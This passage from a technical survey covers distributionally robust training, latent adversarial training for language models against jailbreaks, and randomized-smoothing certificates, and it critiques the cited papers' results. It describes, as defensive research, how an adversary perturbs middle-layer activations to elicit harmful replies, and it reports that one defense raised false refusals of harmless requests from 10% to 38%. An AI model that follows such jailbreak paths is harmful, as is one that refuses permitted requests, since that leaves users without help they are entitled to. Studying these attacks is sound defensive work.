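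The aim is to reduce robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on the test images peaks partway through training and then falls. The experiments used CIFAR-10 images, a ResNet-18 network and attacks that change each pixel by at most 8/255. The results are averages over three runs. "UDR" is a Wasserstein method with a soft limit on movement and no reweighting.

| Training method | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack, best epoch | Accuracy under attack, last epoch |
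|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-ball adversarial training | 84.8% | 52.9% | 45.2% |
| UDR | 83.9% | 53.2% | 46.6% |
| UDR-style movement plus reverse KL | 83.3% | 52.0% | 48.6% |

Reweighting nearly halves the drop from the best epoch to the last, from 6.6 points to 3.4. But the best epoch is slightly worse than with UDR alone, so reweighting doesn't help on this measure if one can use a validation set to stop training at the right time. A larger network on the same images showed the same pattern. The method is more useful when nobody knows in advance when to stop.

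The theorem behind the method does little to support it. Its bound has the same form as the one for the smoothed ball, so it too needs a sample that is large compared with the number of small balls needed to cover the space of examples. Liu and colleagues respond to the worry about dimension by noting that CIFAR-10 images vary in only about 26 independent ways, but 26 dimensions is still too many. With their pixel limit, the balls have a radius of about 0.016, and it takes around $10^{39}$ of them to cover even a 26-dimensional unit cube, while the training set has 50,000 images.

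*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) applies reweighting and movement at different levels. The adversary can choose any proportions for a list of known groups and can also move examples within each group. It moves their activations in the last hidden layer of an image classifier by a Euclidean distance of at most $\varepsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group. A group of 100 therefore gets ten times the radius of a group of 10,000. The algorithm takes one gradient step on the activation, projects it back into the ball, and then raises the weight of groups with high losses.

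Their most telling test uses photographs of celebrities, with hair colour as the label. Blond men are a small minority, and the researchers split the data so that none of them wore glasses in training and all of them did in testing. Their method's accuracy on the worst group was 72.1%, against 59.8% for the standard method, which reweights groups without moving examples. On the ordinary split, the two methods were about a percentage point apart. So moving examples helps when the contents of a group change, which reweighting groups cannot represent.

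A latent ball may contain activations that no input produces. Jo and colleagues therefore prove only that their training objective is an upper bound on the true worst case. They expect the gap to be small because they assume that activations fill a region of the latent space, but acknowledge that this would be hard to prove for a deep network.

### Latent adversarial training for language models

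Searching for a prompt that breaks a language model is slow, because words are discrete and the possible prompts are endless. Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations of a middle layer instead. In its targeted form, each round has four steps:

1. Run the model on a harmful request $x$ as far as layer $s$, and record the activation $h$.
2. Change a perturbation $\delta$ by a gradient step that raises $\ln p_\theta(\text{harmful reply}\mid x,h+\delta)$.
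3. If $\delta$ is now longer than $\varepsilon$, scale it back to length $\varepsilon$. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times. This is projected gradient ascent.
4. Hold $\delta$ fixed and update the model so that it refuses despite the perturbation, while its replies to harmless requests stay close to what they were.

Chen and colleagues formulate this family of methods with a fixed perturbation length instead of an upper limit, so $h$ becomes $h+\varepsilon\,\delta/\|\delta\|$. Raising an upper limit can never weaken the worst case, but in their tests on Qwen2.5-7B, increasing the fixed length beyond 15 made the replies less harmful, apparently because the activations became meaningless to the model.

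Their own method perturbs layer 10 with a vector of length 1.5 for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and 15 for Qwen2.5-7B. The tenfold difference between models of similar size suggests that a Euclidean limit means little unless the scale of the activations is known. Converting either length to a KL radius also requires choosing a noise level $\sigma$. A radius of 2 nats would imply $\sigma=0.75$ for a length of 1.5 and $\sigma=7.5$ for a length of 15. The method also adds the vector at every token of the prompt. If the noise is independent at each token, the divergences add, so a shift of $m=2$ at each of 50 tokens gives 100 nats.

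Latent adversarial training works reasonably well but can make models less useful. Assogba and colleagues compared it with their fixed-vector defence on four models and thirteen kinds of jailbreak. Latent adversarial training reached a higher peak safety score on three models. On Llama-3.1-8B its score was similar, but it reduced the model's general usefulness more. It also used about twice as much training data. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Llama-3-8B refused 10% of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests before targeted latent training and 38% after it.

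### Many directions or different directions

Chen and colleagues argue that the usual latent adversary is too repetitive because it always pushes the model towards the same kind of harmful reply. Their alternative has no target reply. It learns $K=64$ unit vectors and applies each one at layer 10 to every harmful prompt in a batch of eight. The average change in the layer 20 activations for each vector becomes a column of a matrix. Ten gradient steps then increase the matrix's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. This norm is larger when the columns are long and when they point in different directions. For example, two columns of length 1 have a nuclear norm of 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are at right angles.

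The model then learns to refuse under all 64 vectors. This adversary falls between the two related adversaries because it can use several shifts, but each shift is the same for all prompts. The training step averages over the vectors rather than selecting the worst one.

Averaged over seven jailbreak methods, the harmfulness of the replies on a scale from 0 to 100 was as follows:

| Model | No defence | Targeted, one vector per prompt | One shared refusal direction | 64 diverse shared vectors |
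|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 | 10.2 | 8.9 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.7 | 6.6 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.8 | 12.7 | 12.1 | 5.3 |

The middle columns are close together, which suggests that tailoring the vector to the prompt helps little by itself. The diverse vectors do clearly better on average. Much of the gain comes from one jailbreak that disguises requests as code, which the other defences hardly help against. On Llama-3-8B, this jailbreak accounts for about two thirds of the improvement over targeted training. The diverse method also caused fewer false refusals than targeted training on all three models, although its training data included other prompts from the benchmark that measures them, which probably helped. The results have no error bars.

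Chen and colleagues separated the effect of the vectors' diversity from the effect of their number. They learned 512 vectors for Qwen2.5-7B and compared training with no latent adversary, with one targeted vector, with the 64 most dissimilar vectors, and with all 512. The 64 vectors protected the model as well as the full set, and both did much better than the single vector. They conclude that protection depends on covering different behaviours rather than on the number of vectors.

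The experiment supports only part of that conclusion. It shows that 448 of the vectors were unnecessary once the model had trained on 64 diverse ones. It doesn't show that diversity was the reason, because it has no comparison with 64 similar or randomly chosen vectors. In a separate test, going from 16 vectors to 64 helped a great deal and going further helped little, so 64 may be enough regardless of diversity. Geometric diversity is also not sufficient, because an adversary needs directions that are damaging as well as different. The vectors start out random and at right angles to one another, and at that stage only 17% of the replies were harmful. After two steps of training the figure was 72%, even though the resulting changes at layer 20 had become less spread out.

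### Replacing the sphere with an ellipsoid

All the latent methods above limit Euclidean length. The Mahalanobis alternative is $\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta\le r^2$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations, and its effect is easiest to see for a linear classifier. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1 and the score be $w^\top z$. The worst shift lowers the margin to

$$y\,w^\top z-r\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}.$$

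For a linear model, the worst shift reduces every example's margin by the same amount and depends only on the label, so two shift vectors, one per label, cover the whole dataset. To be robust, the classifier has to keep $w^\top\Sigma w$ small by relying less on directions where the data vary a lot.

In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) study which penalty on the weights works best against such an adversary. They derive exact error rates for linear classifiers on Gaussian data, in the limit where the number of examples and the dimension grow in proportion. The best penalty they compared was the dual norm of the perturbation, which here penalises $w^\top\Sigma w$. It gave a lower error under attack than ordinary weight decay, and the advantage grew with the size of the attack. Simulations in 1,000 dimensions agreed with the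 formulas.

A separate bound gives some intuition. With ordinary weight decay, the part of the bound due to the attack is proportional to the largest standard deviation in any direction. With the matched penalty, that factor becomes 1, although other parts of the bound also change. Vilucchio and colleagues define the norm with a matrix $\Sigma_\delta$ that corresponds to $\Sigma^{-1}$ here. Their formula for the error under attack has $\Sigma_\delta$ where this definition implies its inverse.

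This theory shows how to regularise against an ellipsoid of attacks, but it assumes that shape, so it cannot establish that an ellipsoid is the right model of a jailbreak.

In a language model, the change of shape could alter which directions the adversary uses. Suppose two directions in a layer have standard deviations of 5 and 0.2, and the loss has a gradient of 0.1 along the first and 1 along the second. A circle of radius 1.5 has the same area as the ellipse with $r=1.5$.

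| Limit | Shift along the first direction | Shift along the second direction | Increase in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.15 (0.03 standard deviations) | 1.49 (7.5 standard deviations) | 1.51 |
| Ellipse | 6.96 (1.4 standard deviations) | 0.11 (0.6 standard deviations) | 0.81 |

The circle's adversary moves almost entirely along the low-variance direction, to a value that ordinary text would practically never produce. The ellipse's adversary makes a large but ordinary change along the high-variance direction. The ellipse is therefore better if training on unrealistic activations wastes effort or makes the model refuse too much, but worse if jailbreaks work by pushing low-variance directions to strange values, which it hardly allows. With the ellipse, rescaling the layer also leaves $m$ unchanged, so one value of $r$ would at least have the same meaning in Qwen and Llama, where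 Chen and colleagues needed lengths of 15 and 1.5.

A usable estimate of $\Sigma$ for a layer with 4,096 units needs well over 4,096 activations. Adding a small multiple of the identity matrix would keep the ball from having zero width in the directions where activations vary least. Covariance across ordinary text describes how activations vary in general, which may have little to do with attacks. Assogba and colleagues record how activations change when a jailbreak surrounds a harmful request. The covariance of such changes would relate more directly to attacks, though it would favour known jailbreaks.

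None of these papers on latent training compares a spherical limit with a covariance-shaped one, so there is no direct evidence that the ellipsoid would make a language model safer. A fair comparison would have to match the two adversaries in strength, for instance by adjusting $\varepsilon$ and $r$ until both cause harmful replies equally often before training, then test the trained models on jailbreaks not used to estimate $\Sigma$.

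## Certifying a prediction with a divergence bound

Randomised smoothing can prove, for one input at a time, that no small perturbation changes the prediction, whereas adversarial training only makes such perturbations harder to find. The method adds independent Gaussian noise to many copies of an input $x$, runs a trained classifier $f$ on each copy, and returns the class that gets the most votes. If that class's share of the votes is large enough, no perturbation shorter than a computable radius can change the result. A small perturbation can push a single point across a decision boundary, but it moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly compared with the cloud's width, so the vote shares cannot change much.

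Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact radius for Gaussian noise. Let the noise have standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate, let the winner's share be $p_A$, and let no other class have more than $p_B$. The winner then survives every perturbation whose ordinary length is below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

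where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian distribution function. The radius is exact in the sense that the vote shares alone justify no larger one. With two classes it simplifies to $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

Nobody can compute a neural network's vote shares exactly, so Cohen and colleagues drew 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a lower confidence limit on $p_A$, which leaves each certificate with at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Even when all 100,000 votes agree, this lower limit is only about 99.993%, which caps the radius at about $3.8\sigma$.

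More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote share, but it also makes the votes less accurate. On ImageNet with $\sigma=0.25$, the smoothed classifier was right on 67% of test images, and both right and certified at radius 0.5 on 49%. With $\sigma=1$, it was right on 44%, and both right and certified at radius 3 on 12%. For scale, a perturbation of length 1 could change a thousand pixels by 8 steps out of 255.

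### From a divergence ball to a radius

A divergence ball gives a smaller radius than the exact formula, but the proof is shorter and also works in cases where the exact formula fails. Let $P=N(x,\sigma^2I)$ be the distribution of the noisy copies and $Q=N(x+\delta,\sigma^2I)$ their distribution after an attack $\delta$ of length $r$. With two classes, let $p$ be the losing class's share under $P$.

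1. By the formula for Gaussians with the same covariance, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=r^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Every shift of length up to $r$ therefore lies in the KL ball of that radius.
2. The classifier $f$ turns each noisy copy into a vote, which cannot increase the divergence (the data-processing inequality), so the vote distributions before and after the attack are at least as close as $P$ and $Q$.
3. To change the result, the attack must raise the losing share from $p$ to at least one half. By the two-outcome calculation, this requires a divergence of at least
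$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{1/2}{p}+\tfrac12\ln\frac{1/2}{1-p}=-\tfrac12\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big).$$
4. If $r^2/(2\sigma^2)$ is below that number, the attack fails.

Solving for $r$ gives the certified radius $\sigma\sqrt{-\ln(4p(1-p))}$. With $\sigma=1$ and class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the required divergence is 0.511 nats and the certified radius is 1.01, compared with an exact radius of 1.28.

The chi-squared ball gives 1.01 as well. A shift of length $r$ has a chi-squared divergence of $e^{r^2/\sigma^2}-1$, and raising the losing share to one half requires

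$$\frac{(\frac12-p)^2}{p(1-p)}=\frac{1}{4p(1-p)}-1.$$

Setting the two equal gives $r^2/\sigma^2=-\ln(4p(1-p))$, the same radius as the KL bound. This agreement is specific to a tied vote, where the likelihood ratios of the two classes are $1/(2p)$ and $1/(2(1-p))$, and their average equals their product. Chi-squared depends on the average and KL on the logarithm of the product.

With reverse KL the required divergence is $p\ln(2p)+(1-p)\ln(2(1-p))$, or 0.368 nats here. The radius falls to 0.86.

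Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, had already used this kind of argument before the exact radius was known. They used the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$,

$$D_\alpha(Q\|P)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln E_P[L^\alpha],$$

which is $\alpha r^2/(2\sigma^2)$ for a shift of length $r$. It approaches KL as $\alpha$ goes to 1, and at $\alpha=2$ it equals $\ln(1+\chi^2)$, so it contains both certificates above. Their method tries all orders above 1 and keeps the largest radius.

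| Winner's share, two classes, $\sigma=1$ | Exact | KL or chi-squared | Best Rényi order | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 0.86 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.80 | 1.91 | 1.13 |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 2.35 | 2.58 | 1.17 |

*Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees* (Hayes, 2020) compares several divergences and ranks chi-squared above KL for every vote share. This ranking results from an error: the comparison takes the KL divergence between the two Gaussians to be $r^2/\sigma^2$, twice the true value. That value would be correct for noise with variance $\sigma^2/2$, which is what the paper's generalised Gaussian has. The error reduces the KL radius at a 90% share from 1.01 to 0.71. With the correct divergence, KL and chi-squared tie for two classes, and KL is slightly better for more. If the shares are 90%,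 5% and 5%, the KL radius is 1.22, the chi-squared radius is 1.20 and the exact radius is 1.46.

### What the ball gives away

The exact proof considers only shifted Gaussians. It finds the classifier most vulnerable to a shift $\delta$ of length $r$ among those that give the losing class 10% of the vote at $x$. The likelihood ratio of $Q$ to $P$ increases in the direction of $\delta$, so the losing share grows most when all the losing votes lie beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. The shift then raises that share to $\Phi(r/\sigma-\Phi^{-1}(0.9))$, which reaches one half at $r=1.28\sigma$. No larger radius can be certified because some classifiers do have such a boundary.

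At $r=1.01$ the most damaging shift raises the losing share only to 39%. The KL ball of the same radius also contains a distribution that makes every losing copy five times as common and every winning copy 44% less common, which ties the vote. No attack on the input can produce that distribution, because moving the input only shifts the Gaussian. But the certificate must cover every distribution in the ball, so the certified radius is only 1.01. For narrow majorities the KL radius is about 80% of the exact radius, falling towards 71% as the vote approaches unanimity.

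The reverse KL radius falls much further short of the exact radius at the top of the table, where it barely grows. Suppose the vote is unanimous, so that $P$ gives the losing class probability zero. The KL, chi-squared and exact radii are then all infinite. But a mixture with half its mass from $P$ and half on the losing class ties the vote, and its reverse KL divergence is at most $-\ln\tfrac12=\ln 2$ for any classifier. A reverse KL certificate therefore cannot exceed $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln2}$, or about $1.18\sigma$.

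There is therefore no reason to use a divergence certificate for ordinary Gaussian smoothing, but it is more useful when the exact calculation is hard or impossible. *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) generalises the approach beyond the restricted kinds of noise in earlier work. It replaces the set of shifted distributions with an f-divergence ball and solves the resulting convex problem. *CRFL* (2021) applies the KL version to noise on a model's parameters instead of its input, to defend against backdoors that participants in shared training might plant.

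Exact methods have since covered more kinds of noise. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan et al., 2020) derives certificates for many noise distributions by working out how fast a region's probability can grow as the noise shifts. For attacks limited by the sum of the absolute pixel changes, smoothing with uniform noise certified 55% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, compared with 48% for the Laplace noise used in earlier work.

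### Discarding some of the noisy copies

Some systems discard noisy copies that are infeasible or that the classifier is unsure about, then count votes among the rest. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (September 2026) examine how this affects the certificate in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*. The exact formula applies to the Gaussian probability of a fixed event. It does not apply directly to a share of the retained votes, which is a ratio of two such probabilities, because the denominator changes as the input moves. If a filter keeps one copy in ten and 90% of those vote for a class, the Gaussian probability of "retained and voted for this class" is only 9%.

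Their simplest counterexample is one-dimensional, with $\sigma=1$. The filter keeps noisy values below −1, which vote for one class, and values above 1, which vote for the other. At an input of −0.1, the winning class has 57.6% of the retained votes, and the exact formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the vote is tied by symmetry at zero, which is only 0.1 away.

This mistake occurs in AuditVotes, a published defence that keeps only copies the classifier labels with more than 90% confidence and puts the share of retained votes into the exact formula. For its released CIFAR-10 model, this gives 60% of test images as correctly classified and certified at radius 0.5. A valid calculation gives 32%, and ordinary smoothing without the filter gives 39%. Khilji and colleagues then chose 128 images from a similar dataset without looking at the model's output and searched for attacks. For 12 of the images,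 they confirmed with fresh noise that the winning class changed inside the claimed radius.

One repair is to apply the exact formula to the joint probabilities of being retained and voting for each class. These are ordinary Gaussian probabilities, so the result is always valid, but they are small when the filter discards many copies. The other repair is a divergence certificate on the retained distribution. Let $P$ and $Q$ now be the distributions of the retained copies before and after an attack $\delta$, and let $C_t$ be their covariance when the attack is a fraction $t$ of the way there. Then

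$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\frac{1}{\sigma^4}\int_0^1 t\,\delta^\top C_t\,\delta\,dt.$$

If the variance of the retained copies is at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, wherever the input moves, the integral is at most $r^2/(2\sigma^2)$. This is the same bound as without a filter, so the rest of the KL proof still applies, using the shares of the retained votes.

The divergence certificate can remain valid when the exact formula fails because it is looser, so it can also cover some distributions that are not Gaussian. Suppose $\sigma=1$ and the filter keeps only two narrow bands around −0.95 and 0.95, each voting for a different class. Near a tie, moving the input changes each class's vote share by about 47 percentage points per unit. An event's probability under an unfiltered Gaussian can change by at most 40 points per unit, so the exact formula underestimates how fast the vote can change, while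 the KL certificate allows for 50. At an input 0.1 from the tie, the exact formula gives a radius of 0.119, which is too large, while KL and reverse KL both give about 0.095. Using the joint probabilities gives only 0.041.

The main experiment uses a filter of this kind on all 2,000 images of CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set in the style of CIFAR-10. Khilji and colleagues chose a fixed direction in pixel space using CIFAR-10 training images. The filter keeps a noisy image if its coordinate along that direction, plus an offset, has an absolute value between 0.0625 and 0.25. Since $\sigma$ is also 0.25, the retained coordinate cannot have a variance above $\sigma^2$. The filter does not change the noise in any other direction. To estimate the vote, they drew 100,000 noisy copies of each image, and the filter kept 43% of these on average.

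They call $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ "reverse" and $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ "forward". The table of correctly certified images uses the opposite names, as elsewhere here.

| Certificate | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.3 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered, reverse KL | 829 | 0 | 0 |
| Filtered, KL | 888 | 698 | 329 |
| Filtered, best Rényi order | 892 | 713 | 381 |
| Filtered, exact formula on joint probabilities | 725 | 417 | 0 |
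| No filter, exact formula | 948 | 814 | 529 |

The reverse KL row contains zeros because its radius cannot exceed $0.25\sqrt{2\ln2}$, or 0.294. The joint radius is also limited, to roughly 0.44 with the confidence limits used here, because this filter never keeps more than about 49% of the copies. The first four rows use the same votes from the same filtered classifier, so the differences between them come entirely from the mathematics. Khilji and colleagues originally calculated only one of the divergence rows, reverse KL, and later added the KL and Rényi rows from the saved counts.

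The last row shows why filtering needs a reason. Ordinary smoothing certifies the most images at every radius, and the filter does not noticeably improve the classifier's accuracy (63.2% against 63.0%). The filter avoids more than half of the classifier's evaluations, but ordinary smoothing with the same reduced number still certifies 945, 806 and 522 images. So the divergence certificate is valuable to somebody who has to filter, for instance because some noisy copies are physically impossible.

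That person must also prove the variance bound, which is easy for a band but hard for a region defined by a neural network. The bound must hold at every point the attack might reach, so measuring the variance at $x$ is not enough. Khilji and colleagues make no such claim for the AuditVotes filter, where joint probabilities remain the valid method. None of this is necessary if the retained region is convex, because the exact formula then holds for the retained shares too.

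### Noise with an unequal covariance

If the noise has covariance $\Sigma$, whitening makes it equal in every direction, and the same proofs apply. With two classes, the exact certificate covers all shifts with Mahalanobis length $m<\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, and the KL certificate covers those with $m<\sqrt{-\ln(4p_A(1-p_A))}$. Both regions are ellipsoids of the same shape.

Such a certificate is hard to compare with an ordinary one because the result depends on how the region's size is measured. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022) reports the largest sphere inside the region, whose radius depends only on the smallest variance. *ANCER* (2021) compares volumes, and chooses the covariance for each test input to make the volume as large as possible. For example, if the noise has variance 1.8 in one direction and 0.2 in the other, a 90% vote certifies an ellipse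 with semi-axes of 1.72 and 0.57. Equal noise with variance 0.6 would certify a circle of radius 0.99 if it gave the same vote. The ellipse has the same area as this circle, but the largest circle that fits inside the ellipse has a 42% smaller radius.

*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) also argues for measuring the whole region. But even protection in directions that no attacker would choose increases the volume. In an image with 3,072 numbers, multiplying the noise along one direction by ten multiplies the volume by ten but leaves the classifier as exposed as before in the other 3,071. If the likely attacks have a known shape, it makes more sense to check whether the ellipsoid contains them.

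Attacks that may change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$ remain hard to certify, because an ellipsoid fits a box badly in high dimensions. Yang and colleagues prove that the $\varepsilon$ certifiable from vote shares alone shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$ for any noise distribution, so changing the noise does not help much.

A chi-squared certificate can beat the so-called exact radius when the classifier gives scores instead of bare votes. Let $h$ be the winning class's score, between 0 and 1, with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ over the noisy copies. A shift of Mahalanobis length $m$ can lower the mean by at most $\sqrt{v\,(e^{m^2}-1)}$, so the mean stays above one half whenever

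$$m<\sqrt{\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{(\mu-\frac12)^2}{v}\Big)}.$$

If the scores average 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the limit is 1.68. The exact formula would give 1.28 because it uses only the mean. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) develops a variance-constrained certificate of this kind. It finds that the region has the same shape as *ANCER*'s but differs in size, and can be much larger when the scores hardly vary.

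All these certificates assume that the noise has the same covariance before and after the attack. Súkeník and colleagues show that if the covariance varies with the input, the worst classifier no longer has a flat boundary. Its losing region becomes a ball or the outside of a ball, and the exact radius no longer has a simple formula. The KL proof still holds, but in high dimensions even a small change in variance uses up the divergence budget, leaving none for a shift of the mean.

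### Carrying a latent certificate back to the input

Smoothing can also be applied inside the network. An encoder $h$ maps the input to a latent vector, the rest of the network classifies noisy copies of $h(x)$, and the majority class is the prediction. This takes much less compute than adding noise to the input, because the encoder runs only once. The resulting certificate bounds how far the latent vector can move without changing the prediction. This is sufficient if the threat is an attack on the activations, as in latent adversarial training.

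To protect against changes to the input, one also has to know how much the encoder can stretch distances. Suppose that for every $x'$ in the region of interest

$$\|h(x')-h(x)\|\le K\|x'-x\|.$$

If the map from input to latent space stretches distances by at most a factor of $K$, a latent radius of $r$ guarantees an input radius of $r/K$. With $\sigma=1$, a 90% vote and $K=4$, the exact latent radius of 1.28 becomes 0.32 at the input, and the KL radius of 1.01 becomes 0.25. If the latent noise has covariance $\Sigma$, one must measure latent distances in $K$ as Mahalanobis distances, and directions with little noise can make $K$ very large.

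The bound $K$ must be proved to hold throughout the input ball, not only at $x$. Cohen and colleagues describe global bounds of this kind as very loose for expressive networks, and the best local bound as intractable to compute. In *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*, Zeng, Su and Huang (2021) avoid this problem by building the encoder from orthogonal layers, whose stretching is known by design. They report competitive certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with much less computation. Because the encoder must be built this way, the method cannot simply use a pretrained one.

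Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, do start from a pretrained image encoder. They fine-tune it so that each class looks roughly Gaussian in latent space, fit a mean $\mu_i$, a covariance $\Sigma_i$ and a frequency $\pi_i$ to each class, and choose the class with the highest score

$$-(z-\mu_i)^\top\Sigma_i^{-1}(z-\mu_i)-\ln|\Sigma_i|+2\ln\pi_i.$$

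The difference between two scores is a quadratic function of $z$, so a formula gives a distance within which the winning class cannot change, without noise or voting. When all classes share one covariance, the difference is linear and the distance is $M/(2c)$, where $M$ is the lead of the winning class $A$ over the runner-up and $c$ is the largest value of $\|\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_A-\mu_i)\|$ over the other classes $i$. For example, suppose two one-dimensional classes have variance 1 and means 0 and 4. At $z=0.5$, the lead is 12 and $c$ is 4, so the formula gives 1.5, which is exactly the distance to the boundary at 2.

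That distance depends only on the fitted scores, so it holds whether or not the latent vectors are Gaussian. The Gaussian assumption matters for predicting how many inputs will be certified. Emmanouilidis and colleagues show that if the true latent distribution lies in the KL ball of radius $\rho$ around the base distribution, here the fitted mixture, certified accuracy is at most $\sqrt{\rho/2}$ below its value under the mixture. A mismatch of 0.02 nats could therefore lower certified accuracy by 10 percentage points. In a 512-dimensional latent space, misjudging every variance by 10% produces a mismatch of 1.2 nats, which raises the possible loss to 77 points. The theorem is therefore informative in a large latent space only if the fit is extremely good.

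The reported results look strong. On CIFAR-10, the method correctly classified and certified 78.2% of images at radius 0.5, against 60.2% for the best earlier method in the comparison. At radius 1, the lead shrinks to one percentage point, 40.5% against 39.5%. On ImageNet at radius 1, the method reached 45.7%, well behind the 67.0% of DensePure, which cleans the noisy images with a diffusion model, but it took under 3 minutes per image compared with DensePure's 36.

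However, these radii are not proven. Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimate $K$ with CLEVER, which samples gradients near the input and extrapolates to the largest one. This estimate can be too low, and if the true $K is twice the estimate, the true guarantee is half the reported radius. The printed formula for the input radius also multiplies only part of the denominator by $K$, which overstates the radius whenever $K$ is above 1. The figures for smoothing rest on a proof with a known error probability, so the 18-point lead at radius 0.5 compares estimated radii with proven ones. A proven bound on $K$ for the fine-tuned encoder would remove this difference, but it would probably be much larger than the estimate, making the certified radii correspondingly smaller.

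## Setting the radius and testing the result

The right radius depends on why the base distribution might be wrong. With 10,000 samples, a radius that allows for sampling error permits a mean shift of about 0.016 standard deviations. A deliberate attack can easily move a model's activations a hundred times as far.

### Radii for sampling error

Suppose $P$ is the empirical distribution of $n$ independent samples, and the modeller wants an upper limit on the true average loss that holds with 95% confidence. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, show that the chi-squared radius should be $2.71/n$. The number 2.71 is the 90th percentile of a squared standard Gaussian, which exceeds it 10% of the time, half of them in the harmful direction. The KL and reverse KL radii are half as large, $1.35/n$. The worst case is then approximately

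$$\text{sample mean}+1.645\times\frac{\text{standard deviation of the loss}}{\sqrt n},$$

which is the textbook upper confidence limit for a mean.

A ball this small only has to contain some reweighting of the data whose average loss is at least as high as the true average loss. It need not contain the true distribution, so *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2016) can use a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, however many outcomes there are. Covering the mean of a 512-dimensional latent vector takes 512 degrees of freedom, which raises the allowed shift at 10,000 samples from 0.016 to about 0.24. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) describes another target, a ball that contains at least one distribution with the same best parameters as the true distribution.

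The radius should shrink like $1/n$. Kuhn and colleagues note that a margin that shrinks faster than sampling error soon becomes negligible, while one that shrinks more slowly comes to dominate the result. For a neural network, $1.35/n$ is better treated as a minimum, because Duchi and colleagues' exact coverage result assumes a unique best set of parameters, which networks lack, and Liu and colleagues note that such small balls usually require limits on the model class's complexity.

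A modeller can also calibrate the radius by experiment. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) solves the robust problem at each candidate radius and counts how often the robust value covers the average loss on separate batches of data. It warns that covering a batch's average is different from covering the true mean.

None of these methods accounts for deliberate attack. They measure how far an estimate is likely to be from the distribution that produced the data. This distance goes to zero as the data accumulate, but an attacker doesn't become weaker when the defender collects more samples. For the sampling formula to give a shift of $m=2$, $n$ would have to be less than one.

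### Radii for shifts and attacks

A modeller who is worried about a change in conditions can measure one that has already happened, by taking latent vectors from two datasets, such as two regions or two years, and computing the Mahalanobis length $m$ of the difference between their means. This length needs a correction because the means of two samples from the same distribution also differ. With $n$ vectors in each dataset, chance alone adds about $2d/n$ to $m^2$. In a layer with 4,096 units and 10,000 examples per dataset, chance adds 0.82, so two identical populations would appear to be 0.9 apart. The modeller can find how much to subtract from $m^2$ by splitting one dataset at random. The KL radius is $m^2/2$, using the corrected $m$.

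A radius based on a measured shift covers only changes of a size already seen, so it helps to know how much performance suffers when the radius is wrong. *Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (2020) trained a decision rule at a KL radius of 0.2 and tested it at radii from 0.02 to 0.4. Its worst-case reward was slightly higher than the ordinary rule's at every radius, with 0.216 against 0.214 at the smallest, 0.117 against 0.113 at 0.2, and 0.065 against 0.060 at the largest. The paper concludes that the method is insensitive to the training radius, but it varied only the test radius.

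Attacks are usually specified by a norm budget $\varepsilon$, which converts to $m=\varepsilon/\sigma$ if the base covariance is $\sigma^2I$. If the variances are unequal, no value of $m$ matches the norm ball exactly. The ellipsoid contains the whole ball only if $m$ is at least $\varepsilon$ divided by the smallest standard deviation, and it lies inside the ball only if $m$ is at most $\varepsilon$ divided by the largest. With variances of 1.8 and 0.2 and $\varepsilon=1$, those limits are 2.24 and 0.75, which correspond to KL radii of 2.5 and 0.28. Protection against every perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ requires the larger radius.

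When there is no shift to measure and no attack to match, the modeller can plot what robustness costs. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Is a Multi-Objective Problem*, define worst-case sensitivity as the rate at which the expected loss rises when the ball starts to grow:

$$S=\lim_{\rho\to0}\frac{\max_Q E_Q[\ell]-E_P[\ell]}{\sqrt\rho}=\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)}{f''(1)}}.$$

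This is the same multiple of the loss's standard deviation as in the small-radius formulas for the worst case. Solving the robust problem at many radii traces a curve of average loss against sensitivity.

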